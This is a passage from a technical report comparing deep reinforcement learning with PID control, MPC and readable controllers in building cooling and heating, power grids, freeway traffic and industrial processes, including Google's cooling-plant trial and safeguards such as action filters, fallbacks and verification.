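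Liu and colleagues chose the limit on the correction based on performance. If the limit is too tight, the correction can't reach the best setting, and if it is too loose, there are more possibilities to learn about. The best limit was about 60% of the full range on the two smaller networks and 30% on the largest. *Reducing Action Space* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) had earlier applied the same reasoning, using an approximate model to narrow the choices open to RL.

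A correction of 1 megavar in the wrong direction might still push a voltage outside its limits. Drift is less of a concern because a device's setting affects only the current step in this simulation. Supporting a safety claim would require calculating the voltages that the worst permitted corrections could cause, using line data that the operator can trust. The study tested average performance and did not calculate these voltages.

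### Pumped storage and data-center power

A pumped-storage plant uses surplus electricity to pump water uphill. In *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Park and Kim (2026) chose the bound on their learned correction with the worst case in mind. They criticize earlier residual voltage control for using its bound to make learning easier rather than to certify the behavior of the combined controller.

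In their design, a PI controller adjusts the gate that controls water flow so that the plant uses the agreed average power in every five-minute block. The network changes only the pump's speed, keeping it within 4 Hz of the normal 50 Hz. Kwon and colleagues argue that the gate can always compensate for changes this small, so a bad speed might waste energy or wear out the pump but would not break the agreement. They tested the design in one-hour simulations and measured wear with an index that combines efficiency losses, power fluctuations and gate movements.

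| Controller | Power error, normal demand (MW) | Wear index, normal demand | Power error, difficult demand (MW) | Wear index, difficult demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI at fixed speed | 0.191 | 0.0134 | 1.164 | 0.0156 |
| PI with learned speed | 0.300 | 0.0036 | 1.179 | 0.0068 |
| MPC | 0.616 | 0.0060 | 1.295 | 0.0120 |

The learned speed cut the wear index by 73% and 56% but made power errors somewhat larger. It also beat MPC, though this MPC had a prediction horizon of only 45 seconds in a task with five-minute blocks.

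A neural network may not be necessary here. In the simulation, the most efficient speed in hertz is a simple function of the demand $D$ in megawatts:

$$\omega=50-3\,\frac{D-50}{20}$$

The line falls from 53 Hz at 30 MW to 47 Hz at 70 MW. The trained network stayed within about 0.06 Hz of it on average, and one of the network's inputs was its current distance from the line. An engineer could program the formula directly, but the study didn't try this. The simulation also gets the pump's physics backward. For the same flow, its less efficient pump draws less power, while a real one would draw more, so the exact savings may not carry over to a real plant.

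Data centers that train AI models cause a different problem for the grid, because thousands of processors start and pause together and make power demand swing. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (You, Lou and Yang, 2026) smooths these swings with a battery and a supercapacitor, which stores little energy but reacts quickly. A fixed rule sends the fast part of each swing to the supercapacitor and the rest to the battery. A neural network then adds a limited correction to the commands for both devices, based on a short forecast of demand.

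In a simulated grid with 140 buses, the largest frequency swing at any monitored generator fell from 15.1 to 1.3 millihertz. This reduction appears to be the effect of the whole system, including the storage, so it does not show how much the correction added to the rule. Both devices also accumulate energy, as in the example with a factor of 1, so limiting the power command can't by itself keep them from running empty. You et al. penalize this during training and add a one-step safeguard.

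### Using RL to find two constants

Gu and colleagues went further and removed the network before deployment. They tested their approach on the Industrial Benchmark, the simulated plant from Siemens, where the controller had to raise output from 50 to 70 while limiting energy use and wear. They trained 50 controllers with each of three RL algorithms. The most successful controller learned to keep the gain command at −1 and the shift command at +1. The researchers fixed the two commands at these values and left the velocity to a PI controller, which they retuned for the new conditions.

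| Controller | Score (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|
| PI with gain and shift commands at 0 | −291.56 |
| Best RL run | −204.92 |
| PI with the two constants found by RL | −203.46 |

The small difference between the last two scores means little because each comes from a single 200-step test. Reliability differed much more. With two of the algorithms, including the one that found the constants, training runs either succeeded or failed badly. One failed controller drove the output to 100 instead of 70. The third algorithm gave inconsistent results. With the hybrid, a failed training run wastes computing time but never affects the plant.

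The deployed controller consists of two constants and the two coefficients of a PI loop, so nothing in it is opaque. An engineer can check it with the same methods as any other PI controller. Nobody has to approve the neural network, because engineers can test the constants without knowing where they came from.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the value of RL. Both constants are at the ends of the permitted range, from −1 to 1, so a simple search would have found them. Trying −1, 0 and 1 for each of the two commands, with each of the 100 PI tunings that Gu and colleagues tested per configuration, takes 900 runs of 200 steps, or 180,000 steps. The 50 training runs of the successful algorithm took 1.75 million steps. The plain PI controller scored worse largely because nobody had tuned its other two commands. Liveline Technologies, which sells AI for manufacturing, employs all the researchers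 and funded the project, so it has an interest in showing that RL adds something to PID control.

Two constants, a gain and a shift, may also be too few for a plant whose conditions change. Their best values could change with the target output, and an engineer would then need a table of constants or a short formula.

### Dividing the inputs between RL and MPC

Another way to confine a network is to give it full control of some inputs and none of the others. *Sharing the Control Authority Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Onur, Dabiri and De Schutter, 2026) simulates a freeway that splits into two routes. Every five minutes, MPC decides what share of the traffic a message sign should direct to each route. Every minute, a neural network sets the traffic lights that control the rate at which cars enter from two on-ramps. The paper compares this arrangement with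 using MPC for both tasks, and with using MPC for the routes and PI-ALINEA, a standard formula, for the ramps.

When MPC had an accurate traffic model, using it for both tasks cut total travel time by about 10% compared with no control. The versions with a network or PI-ALINEA on the ramps cut it by about 5%. When MPC had a wrong model and wrong demand forecasts, the advantage of using it for both tasks shrank to about 4%, and the versions with a network were competitive.

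The network's clearest advantage was limiting queues. When the model was wrong, the network trained with the RL algorithm DDPG usually kept queues close to their limits of 100 vehicles on the ramps and 200 on the main road, while full MPC and PI-ALINEA exceeded them by more. A second RL algorithm did worse than DDPG. Training was also unreliable, since one of the five DDPG networks performed much worse than the others when the model was wrong and the demand was noisy.

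PI-ALINEA adjusts each ramp according to the density of traffic just past it and has only three parameters. It was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it doesn't measure the queue, while the network received 81 measurements, including every queue. A rule that lets more cars through when a queue approaches its limit might narrow the gap and would still be easy to read.

The shared design needed about one minute of computing for two and a half hours of traffic, compared with about 28 minutes for full MPC. That difference would matter on a large road network. On this small one, full MPC averaged 11 seconds of computing per minute of traffic on an ordinary desktop computer, so it could probably have run in real time.

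Even when MPC chooses the routes, the route decisions are not fully readable, because MPC predicts traffic by running a copy of the ramp-control network inside its own model. In a follow-up, *Composite-Gradient Learning for Shared Control Authority*, Önür, Dabiri and De Schutter (2026) trained the network to account for its effect on MPC's choices. The average return improved by about 2.4% on a road layout where the route decision directly determined how many cars reached each ramp, mainly because three of the ten trained networks did distinctly better. There was no clear benefit on a layout where the two controllers affected each other less.

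An engineer can print MPC's plan, including the ramp settings it predicts. But if the plan sends most cars to one route because the neural network is likely to hold back traffic on the other, MPC's model and goal don't fully explain the decision, which also depends on that network.

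## The case for keeping the neural controller

Residual policies and shared control confine a neural network to a small part of the job. Some engineers would instead let the network control the plant and add limits, tests and a backup. They accept that nobody can read the policy. They think operators mainly need to know that the controller won't do anything dangerous, and that operators can establish this without knowing how it selects actions.

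### Why accept a controller nobody can read

Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, argue that learned controllers are meant for systems that are hard to model or whose goals are hard to specify, not for beating conventional controllers on problems that control engineers have already solved. By that standard, a large cooling plant is a better test than a house with six measurements. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, worked with a plant that had 176 available measurements and 12 settings. Even with only four values for each continuous setting, there were about 10 million combinations. The best one depends on the weather, the demand for cooling and the condition of the equipment, so hand-written rules are rarely close to the best in all conditions. A decision tree for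 this plant would need 12 numbers at every leaf, one for each setting.

People trust other things they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and experienced plant operators often can't put their judgment into words. In both cases the trust comes from a record of results. The comparison is weaker for a controller that engineers keep retraining, because part of the record belongs to earlier versions. The consequences of a mistake also matter. A slightly wrong setpoint in a cooling plant wastes some electricity for a few minutes, while a wrong switching action on a power grid could black out a district.

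mathbabe's *black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post about auditing algorithms that affect people, makes a blunt version of the argument. It recommends testing whether an algorithm causes harm instead of trying to understand how it works, arguing that explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense. Rudin criticizes explanations on similar grounds but draws the opposite conclusion. The post concedes that harm tests give limited help in fixing a failure, but says that fixing things is not an auditor's job. That answer does not apply to a plant, where someone has to fix failures.

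Control engineers already have tests that work on a black box. Agyei and colleagues include two of them, gain margin and delay margin, among their measures of robustness. The gain margin is how much stronger a controller's reactions could become before the system became unstable, and the delay margin is how much later they could arrive. An engineer can estimate both in simulation by multiplying the controller's output by increasing factors, or delaying it by increasing amounts, until the temperature starts to oscillate. A neural policy may react weakly at 21 °C and strongly at 17 °C, so the engineer has to repeat the test in many conditions.

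### Google's trial in two cooling plants

Luo and colleagues describe the best-documented trial of this approach. Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and the building-controls company Trane ran an RL controller for three months at each of two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

At each site, machines called chillers cool the water that circulates through the buildings. They pass the heat to a second loop of water, the condenser water, which releases it outdoors through cooling towers. The controller picked new setpoints every five minutes:

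1. Read 50 measurements and generate up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obey 59 fixed limits.
2. For each combination, use ten neural networks to predict the energy use over the next 15 minutes and the extreme values of 24 other quantities, such as water temperatures.
3. Discard every combination that the networks expect to push one of those quantities past its limit.
4. Choose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use. In 5% of cases, choose at random instead, favoring promising combinations on which the networks disagree.

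The ten networks differ only in their random starting weights and in the order in which they received the training data. The controller treats their disagreement as a measure of doubt. For a quantity with an upper limit $h$, it keeps a combination $a$ only if

$$\mu(a)+\sigma(a)\le h$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the ten predictions and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Suppose the limit on a water temperature is 45 °F (7.2 °C) and the average prediction is 44.6 °F. With a standard deviation of 0.3 the combination passes, and with 0.6 it fails. Step 4 also adds the standard deviation to the predicted energy use, so the controller normally avoids settings it knows little about.

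The researchers used hand-written rules instead of the networks to decide how many chillers to run. They did this because a chiller could switch on and off at most once every two hours, and the networks' horizon was only 15 minutes.

The RL controller and Trane's existing rules alternated daily. The researchers dropped the first two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The RL controller used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less in the mixed-use building, and it kept to the comfort limits about as well as the rules did. Trane had tuned its rules beforehand, so the savings over an average plant's controls might be larger. Savings were smaller in hot weather with high demand, when the equipment runs near capacity and the controller has few choices. Both trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, so their results aren't a reliable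 estimate of savings over a whole year.

Some of the savings came from making the condenser water colder, which takes more power in the cooling towers but less in the chillers. The controller also compensated for faulty sensors. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The controller set the chiller to 47 °F, and the main sensor then read 45 °F.

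Early versions of the networks could predict well from the weather and demand while ignoring the settings, because the old rules had nearly always chosen the same settings in the same conditions. Such a network can't help to choose a setting, but its prediction errors did not reveal the fault. The researchers found it by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected. For example, running two chillers should take more power than running one at a demand of 200 tons of cooling (about 700 kW), but less at 800 tons. They scored each new network on a few dozen such relationships and used the combined score as the main criterion for deploying it. To improve the score, they gave each group of predictions only the inputs that mattered to it. They also stopped training on records of the old rules, although these were about ten times as plentiful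 as records of the RL controller.

There is little evidence of lasting use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (March 2026) still relied on this trial as its case for RL in commercial cooling, and described it as two field experiments, not a broad rollout. The RL controller deployed in a working data center in 2025 is more recent, but Agyei and colleagues found that same year that deep RL was not as widely used in industry as PID control or MPC.

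The number of RL deployments is uncertain. The survey does not count Google's data-center cooling as confirmed RL, while Luo and colleagues call their algorithm similar to the one used there. The RL label is also debatable for their controller, because it searches for the best action using predictions three steps ahead, which is close to MPC with a neural model.

### What each safeguard guarantees

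Action filters give their strongest guarantee when the limit applies to the action itself, as the 59 limits in Google's trial did. If a chiller's setpoint must lie between 40 and 52 °F, the controller can't request 60 °F, whatever its networks compute.

The other 24 limits applied to the results of actions, so the filter could enforce them only as well as it could predict those results. Reiter and colleagues make the same point about MPC, which can guarantee that a system stays within its limits only relative to a particular model. Using ten networks helps where data are scarce, but all ten learned from the same records and can make the same error. A filter also depends on its sensors. In the 47 °F case, the water was within its limit if the chiller's sensor was wrong. If the main sensor was wrong, the water was 2 °F too warm and the filter could not detect it.

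A fallback controller limits how long a failure lasts. In Google's trial, Trane's rules ran the plant by default, and the RL controller took over only after an operator flipped a switch. The rules resumed automatically if the RL controller exceeded a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action. Either company could also switch the RL controller off at any time, but only Trane could switch it back on.

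A fallback controller works only if it can recover from the state in which the neural controller leaves the system. If the neural controller turns off a chiller just before a hot afternoon, the fallback may have to either wait up to two hours to restart it or break the limit on switching. On a power grid, where faults can spread within seconds, the handover would have to be automatic. An automatic handover also needs a trigger, and a neural controller that wastes energy without breaking any limit may run for months without setting it off.

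Staged trials expose a controller to the real plant gradually. Engineers might first compare its recommendations with the existing controls, then let it run on alternate days, and then leave it in charge. A trial measures average savings well but says little about rare failures. If the chance of a serious failure is $p$ per day, the chance of none in $n$ days is

$$(1-p)^n$$

Three months of alternate days give about 45 days of RL control. If the daily probability of a serious failure were $p=6.4\%$, the chance of getting through those days without one would still be 5%. So a failure-free trial of this length can't rule out, with 95% confidence, a serious failure every 16 days or so. Ruling out more than one failure per decade would take about 30 years without a failure, or one year without a failure across 30 similar plants. Google's team also retrained the networks every day, so the trial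 tested a method of producing controllers rather than one fixed policy.

Mathematical verification can cover every input in a range, including those that never occurred in a trial. A simple method calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit in a network can take. Consider a tiny network that sets a heat pump's power to

$$u=0.3\max(0,\,21-T)-0.1\max(0,\,20-T)$$

where $T$ is the room temperature in °C. An engineer wants proof that the power is at least 40% whenever the room is between 17 and 19 °C. The first unit then lies between 2 and 4, and the second between 1 and 3. Combining the worst values gives $0.3\times2-0.1\times3=0.3$, so the method guarantees only 30%. The true minimum is 50%, because the two worst values occur at different temperatures. If the engineer splits the range at 18 °C and repeats the calculation, the guarantees are 60% for the colder half and 40% for the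 warmer half, which completes the proof.

The computation needed for splitting grows quickly as inputs are added. Halving the range of each of six inputs gives 64 cases. Google's networks had 62 inputs, counting measurements and settings, so halving each range would give about $4.6\times10^{18}$ cases. Better methods split only where necessary and keep track of how units depend on one another, so the limit isn't a fixed number of weights. In 2017, researchers proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units each. By 2025, verification tools could handle some image classifiers with millions of weights, but they usually proved only that tiny changes to one picture would not change its label. The layer sizes in Google's trial imply more than 8 million weights across the ten networks, and a plant operator would want a proof that covers all weather, not just tiny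 changes from one afternoon's conditions.

A proof about the network could show that the predicted power always rises when another pump starts, but not that the plant will behave as predicted. To prove that the water stays cold enough, engineers would need a model of the plant that they trust, and Google's team had no accurate simulator.

### Are neural networks becoming less opaque?

The case for replacement assumes that networks will remain unreadable, and recent work on language models has challenged this. Researchers long believed that a typical neuron (one hidden unit) mixes unrelated concepts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) proposed as a working hypothesis that most neurons don't. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% had one main function when a neuron's positive and negative activity were counted separately, and only 2–4% remained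 unexplained.

Other studies found similar results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers can describe a model's computation as compactly with neurons as with features extracted by a second, specially trained network. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that people can describe neurons concisely and predict their activity. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

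A person can understand single neurons without understanding a decision that depends on many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active for each word or piece of a word to leave their predictions nearly unchanged. The number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. Nobody could read that many neuron descriptions to check one prediction.

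None of these studies examined a controller, and there are reasons to doubt that the result carries over to the heating network described at the start, although having only 512 hidden units might make it an easier case. A neuron in a language model can stand for something that already has a name, such as the *Titanic*, while a unit in a heating network might respond to 0.4 times the indoor temperature minus 0.1 times the sunlight, which has no name. Readability also depends on the network's design. Cammarata found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of an older image network, but 99–100% were readable after modern changes to its architecture. Controllers are often plain stacks of layers, trained on much less varied data.

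An experiment could settle the question for a given controller. One engineer would briefly describe each of the 512 units, and a second would use the descriptions to predict the setpoint on days neither had seen.

Partial understanding of a neural controller could still be useful. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand networks fully and toward nearer-term safety work, such as inspecting a model's internal activity for signs of unwanted behavior. A plant could similarly have an alarm that sounds when the controller's hidden units show a pattern that was absent from its training. The alarm would warn the operator without explaining what was wrong.

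### The reply from those who would replace it

Advocates of readable controllers answer that a filter blocks only the dangers that someone foresaw. Google's trial supports them, since Luo and colleagues found that plant managers could easily say whether a situation was unacceptable but could not list all such situations in advance. The team had to revise its limits during the trial, and most of the revisions it describes corrected limits that were too strict. Some of these had left the controller with no permitted action or ruled out actions that were routine under the old rules. An overly strict limit is easy to discover because the controller stops or performs worse, whereas a missing limit causes no trouble until the plant is already in danger.

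Someone reading a decision tree can notice a bad rule without having thought of the danger beforehand, although readers can easily miss a fault, as the unreachable branch in the steel-rolling program shows. Defenders of neural controllers can point out that Google's tests of individual settings also caught a fault that nobody had listed as a danger. Those tests worked because engineers knew the right answers.

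Filters also don't show why the controller took a permitted action. An operator who sees a setpoint of 47 °F beside a limit of 45 °F can't tell whether the controller is malfunctioning or compensating for a bad sensor. The researchers worked out the reason by analyzing the data. A written rule that adds 2 °F because a chiller's sensor reads high would give the reason directly and might prompt someone to recalibrate the sensor.

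The trial also depended on readable rules throughout. They served as the fallback, set the number of chillers running, and provided a comparison for the RL controller's outputs. An owner who keeps the neural controller therefore has to maintain both systems. The extra cost is worthwhile only if the network saves more than improved rules would, and the trial didn't test that. The old rules used a fixed setpoint for the condenser water, even though the best setpoint varies with the weather and demand. An engineer could replace the fixed setpoint with a short formula, perhaps fitted to the RL controller's outputs, and measure how much of the 9% and 13% savings remains over the improved rules.

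## How much performance deep reinforcement learning gains over PID and model predictive control

The performance an operator loses by replacing a neural controller depends on how much better that controller performs than a good classical one. Google's trial compared RL only with the plants' existing rules, not with improved rules, a well-tuned PID loop or MPC. Few researchers have made these comparisons on real equipment, and simulations have produced conflicting results.

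### A field comparison in one house

Mulayim and colleagues made the most direct comparison in the Indiana house, an occupied, all-electric 208 m² home built in the 1920s. MPC and an RL controller each ran the heat pump for about a month. Earlier published tests of RL in homes totaled only 43 days. Both controllers sent the thermostat a new setpoint every hour, planned 24 hours ahead, and aimed for 18 °C from midnight to 6 a.m. and 20 °C for the rest of the day. The baseline was the thermostat alone, following the occupants' settings.

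To allow for the weather, the researchers fitted a straight line to the daily electricity use $E$ under each controller:

$$E=\beta\,(x-x_0),\qquad \text{saving}=1-\frac{\beta_{\text{controller}}}{\beta_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Here $x$ is the day's average outdoor temperature and $x_0$, about 9.8 °C, is the temperature at which the line reaches zero. Each degree colder added 5.25 kWh under the baseline, 4.29 under MPC and 4.14 under RL. On a day that averages 0 °C, the lines give 51.4, 42.0 and 40.5 kWh.

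| | Baseline | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of data | 65 | 23 | 23 |
| Saving at the same outdoor temperature (95% interval) | – | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9) | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.3) |
| Saving at the same indoor–outdoor difference (95% interval) | – | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2) | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9) |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

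RL saved slightly more than the baseline by the first measure and slightly less by the second, which excludes savings from keeping the house colder. The last row is calculated with a standard comfort formula, and practitioners usually accept values up to 10%. The occupants reported discomfort three times under RL. The first report came on the second day, when the house had become quite cold and the controller was still adjusting. The other two came in mid-February, when the house was at 18 °C, the temperature the occupants had asked for at that time, so those complaints may be due more to the requested temperature than to the controller.

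The savings don't show whether RL or MPC is better. RL was ahead by 2.8 percentage points, but the interval for the difference runs from 25.0 points in favor of RL to 19.6 points in favor of MPC. This interval is a better check than whether the controllers' separate intervals overlap, because two controllers can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap a little. If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 80% of the time.

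That interval is probably too wide. Its margin of ±22.3 points is what one gets by treating the two savings as independent ($\sqrt{13.3^2+17.9^2}=22.3$). But both savings use the same baseline, so an error in the baseline would shift them in the same direction and partly cancel out in the difference between them. Even so, the RL estimate is so uncertain that a better calculation would still give a margin of at least ±12 points.

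The uncertainty intervals also don't account for the time between the trials. The baseline and MPC data come from the winter of 2022–23, while RL ran in January and February 2025. If the family's habits or the house changed in those two years, the comparison counts the effect of that change as an effect of RL.

The RL controller also had only six physical parameters and three cost weights, and it chose each action by solving a planning problem, as MPC does, so it was not a deep black box. Mulayim and colleagues call the boundary between MPC and this kind of RL blurry. The experiment compares two readable controllers and provides no evidence about a network with 70,000 weights.

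The difference in labor may matter more than the difference in savings. The first MPC installation took about 190 days of a doctoral student's time, including 40 days of work that would have to be repeated in another house. The RL controller took about 45 days, but it reused the sensors and software from the MPC project. The researchers still estimate that a new house would take nine days of work for MPC and six for RL. One day of an engineer's time could cost more than $1,000, which is several years of savings for a typical home, so neither controller would pay for itself at that rate.

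RL also required a new kind of maintenance. Communication and measurement failures interrupted it five times, and it lost about seven days of operation. If a command never reaches the thermostat but the log records it as carried out, a controller that learns from the log will learn the wrong effect of that command on the house. The same failure also makes MPC with a fixed model lose the command, but its model doesn't change.

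### Larger buildings, and how far to trust a field test

*Long-term experimental evaluation and comparison of advanced controls for HVAC systems* (Wang and Dong, 2024) reports a longer experiment that compared deep RL with two other methods for controlling heating, ventilation and air conditioning in a real test building over more than five months. Data-driven predictive control, a relative of MPC that plans with a model fitted to records, cut energy use by more than 50% relative to the baseline. RL cut it by 48%, and differentiable predictive control, which uses a model to train a policy in advance, cut it by 30.6%.

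The two policies trained in advance were 17 points apart, while RL came within a few points of the planner, so how a policy is trained can matter more than the choice between a policy and a planner. Most failures came from the software connection to the building's equipment rather than the control methods. The planner took minutes to make each decision and the two policies took milliseconds, but RL took hours to train. The planner performed worse when its room-level and system-level parts lacked information about each other.

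Savings of around 50% are unusual. Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed 104 papers with 206 field tests of MPC and RL in buildings, and concluded that 71% of the papers used methods that may give unreliable estimates of savings. They identified three common causes of exaggerated savings.

Some studies compare a real controller with a simulated baseline. Simulations of buildings often have errors as large as the 10–20% savings that advanced control typically delivers. Researchers also have to tune these models by hand, and one who hopes for a good result may unconsciously settle on a model that overstates the baseline's energy use.

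Other studies control only a few rooms. If a controller lets an empty office cool down, heat flows in from the office next door, which then needs more heating. Studies that measure only the first office overstate the saving because they leave out this extra heating. In commercial buildings, average reported energy savings were 27% in tests of part of a building and 13% in tests of whole buildings, a statistically significant difference.

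Short tests can similarly overstate savings, because a building's structure stores heat. Suppose a building uses 100 kWh a day and its structure releases 50 kWh for each degree it cools. A controller that lets the structure cool by one degree during a three-day test appears to save 17%, but the old controls then have to replace that heat. Over 30 days, the same effect is under 2%. In homes, average reported cost savings were 57% in tests shorter than a week and 22% in longer ones.

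After excluding such studies and a few with incomplete reports, Khabbazi and colleagues had 53 tests left. With longer tests weighted more heavily, cost savings averaged 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings, and energy savings averaged 22% and 15%. These averages mostly reflect MPC, which was used in the large majority of the field tests. There is very little evidence on deep RL in homes. Mulayim and colleagues list earlier tests, including a five-day trial with cost savings of 11–21% against a simulated baseline and another five-day trial with energy savings of 27%. Only Montazeri and colleagues' controller ran for a month, and it saved 26–32%. None of these trials compared deep RL with MPC.

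### Comparisons on a simulated house

Simulation removes most of these problems because researchers can test every controller on the same house in the same weather. The Brussels house from BOPTEST has become a common test case. In November 2026, Liebeskind and colleagues used it to compare a PI controller, MPC and two deep RL algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and DDPG. They tested comfort as a cost, where the controller may let the temperature leave the comfort range if the energy saved is worth the penalty, and as a constraint, where the temperature should never leave the range. No controller could fully meet the constraint, because the heat pump can't cool and a test can start outside the range. In practice, the constraint acted as a very large penalty.

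The table gives averages over three 14-day test periods. One degree-hour is an hour spent one degree outside the comfort range. The rows with comfort as a cost use the largest of the 12 penalty weights that the researchers compared.

| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Discomfort (degree-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| PI | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC, comfort as a cost | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC, comfort as a cost | 2.11 | 13.1 |
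| DDPG, comfort as a cost | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| MPC, comfort as a constraint | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC, comfort as a constraint | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG, comfort as a constraint | 2.76 | 12.7 |

When the objective penalized discomfort, MPC used 14% less energy than PI control, and the two neural controllers used 15–16% less. The neural controllers therefore used at most about 2% less energy than MPC, and they allowed twice as much discomfort.

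A single weight shows only one trade-off between energy and comfort, so the researchers also compared the methods across eight weights and three test periods, which gave 24 results for each method. MPC offered a trade-off at least as good on both energy and comfort for 12 of the 24 SAC results and 17 of the 24 DDPG results. SAC matched or beat 7 of the 24 MPC results on both measures, and DDPG matched or beat 3. MPC was stronger in the two cold periods, and SAC was stronger in the mildest one.

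However, MPC had more information. It received exact forecasts of the weather and the heat from the family for the next 24 hours, and a filter estimated the wall and floor temperatures. The neural controllers received only weather forecasts, for a few points in the next 12 hours. MPC would have less of an advantage in a real house.

Earlier comparisons summarized by Liebeskind and colleagues disagree on whether deep RL or MPC performs better. In one study of the same house, MPC beat three deep RL algorithms. In a study of homes that shifted their electricity use in response to the grid, deep RL achieved 62% of MPC's cost saving. Over a simulated year in another building, the deep RL algorithm SAC cut energy use by 7.1%, while three versions of MPC cut it by 7.2–8.4%. But on systems that combined several forms of energy, RL beat a linear MPC whose predictions contained realistic errors.

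Ruiz de Vargas, Raisch and colleagues (2026), in *Counter-Dyna*, cite a study in which both MPC and deep RL came within 10% of the theoretical optimum on a combined measure of cost, comfort and smooth operation. If that holds more widely, neither method has much room to beat the other. The RL method they propose needed five weeks of operating experience, whereas earlier methods that learned a model of the building needed 6–12 months. It learns to predict only what the controller can influence, such as the room temperature, and takes the weather and prices from records. They estimate cost savings of 5.3–17.0% with the RL algorithm PPO.

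### Power, traffic and industrial processes

On a simulated power grid, Ruddick compared MPC, deep RL and decision trees. The controller had to adjust a solar plant, a wind farm and a large storage unit to limit energy losses and keep the grid within safe limits. Of the deep RL algorithms, SAC came close to MPC given perfect forecasts. PPO did worse, and three of its training runs were so poor that Ruddick left them off the chart. The trees, which a search had found without a neural teacher, also came close to MPC. Apart from a few failed runs, SAC was slightly better than the trees, so replacing the network here would reduce performance slightly.

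Simpler controllers have kept up with RL in other sectors too. On real home batteries and car chargers, RL was the most expensive method that Ruddick and colleagues tested. On Onur and colleagues' simulated freeway, a neural network controlling the ramps cut travel time no more than a standard formula did, although it kept queues shorter. In Gu and colleagues' process-control experiment, the best RL controller had a 30% smaller penalty than the original PI controller, but no advantage once the PI controller used the two constants that RL had found.

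| Task and study | Controllers | Result | Test setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating a house (Mulayim and colleagues) | Thermostat, MPC, physics-based RL | MPC saved 18.1%, RL 20.9%; no significant difference | Occupied house, different winters |
| Climate control in a building (Wang and Dong) | Baseline, predictive control, RL | Predictive control saved over 50%, RL 48% | Real test building, over five months |
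| Heating a house (Liebeskind and colleagues) | PI, MPC, deep RL | MPC saved 14%, deep RL 15–16% with twice MPC's discomfort | Simulation, exact forecasts |
| Cooling two plants (Luo and colleagues) | Existing rules, RL with neural models | RL saved 9% and 13% | Real plants, three months each |
| Running a small grid (Ruddick) | MPC, deep RL, decision trees | SAC and trees close to MPC, PPO worse | Simulation, perfect forecasts for MPC |
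| Home battery and car charger (Ruddick and colleagues) | Rules, MPC, trees, RL | RL cost 25.5% more; the others within 0.6% of one another | Real hardware, 48 days |
| Freeway traffic (Onur and colleagues) | MPC alone, MPC with deep RL, MPC with a formula | Travel time fell by about 10%, 5% and 5% | Simulation, accurate traffic model |
| Industrial Benchmark (Gu and colleagues) | PI with tuned constants, deep RL | PI ahead by less than 1% | Simulation, one test run each |

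### Why the comparisons conflict

A weak baseline can make the gain from reinforcement learning look larger than it is. In the BOPTEST comparison, the PI controller had no information about when the family would return, so it started heating only when the comfort range narrowed. About half of its discomfort occurred in the two hours after such a change. An engineer could add a timer to start the heating earlier, and comparing against that controller would more fairly measure how much a neural network improves comfort. Researchers also often put much more effort into tuning the new method than the old one. Liebeskind and colleagues ran 128 trials to tune each RL algorithm at each weight, but kept the PI tuning that came with the benchmark.

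MPC can also have an unfair advantage if a researcher gives it perfect forecasts or fits its model to the same simulator it will control. The result then shows the best MPC could do, rather than how it would perform in a building with a wrong forecast and a missing sensor. This helps explain why RL can beat MPC when predictions contain errors and lose when they don't.

Differences in the objective can reverse a ranking. In the BOPTEST results for one house, SAC uses 8% less energy than MPC when SAC treats comfort as a cost and MPC treats it as a constraint, but 30% more when these treatments are swapped. Agyei and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the same cost function to all the controllers they compared, which were four deep RL methods and a classical linear controller.

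Training the same algorithm twice can produce very different controllers. Across five training runs, SAC with comfort as a cost averaged 13.1 degree-hours of discomfort, with a standard deviation of 5.9. If results are normally distributed, the best of five runs would average about 6.3, slightly better than MPC's 6.5. A researcher who reported only the best run would therefore conclude that RL had matched MPC, even though a typical run has twice the discomfort. The result of a single run could fall almost anywhere between those two levels.

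Finally, most tests take place in the simulator used to train the policy, or in a near copy of it. Liebeskind and colleagues trained their networks in a fast version of the house that differed from the test version by at most 0.054 °C. No real house will match its simulator so closely. Many simulators also let the controller train on a week in April and then a week in February, which Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues call time travel. A controller that learns in a real building must learn from the seasons in order, so it may have to handle a cold spell before it has trained on one.

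### Where deep RL has the advantage

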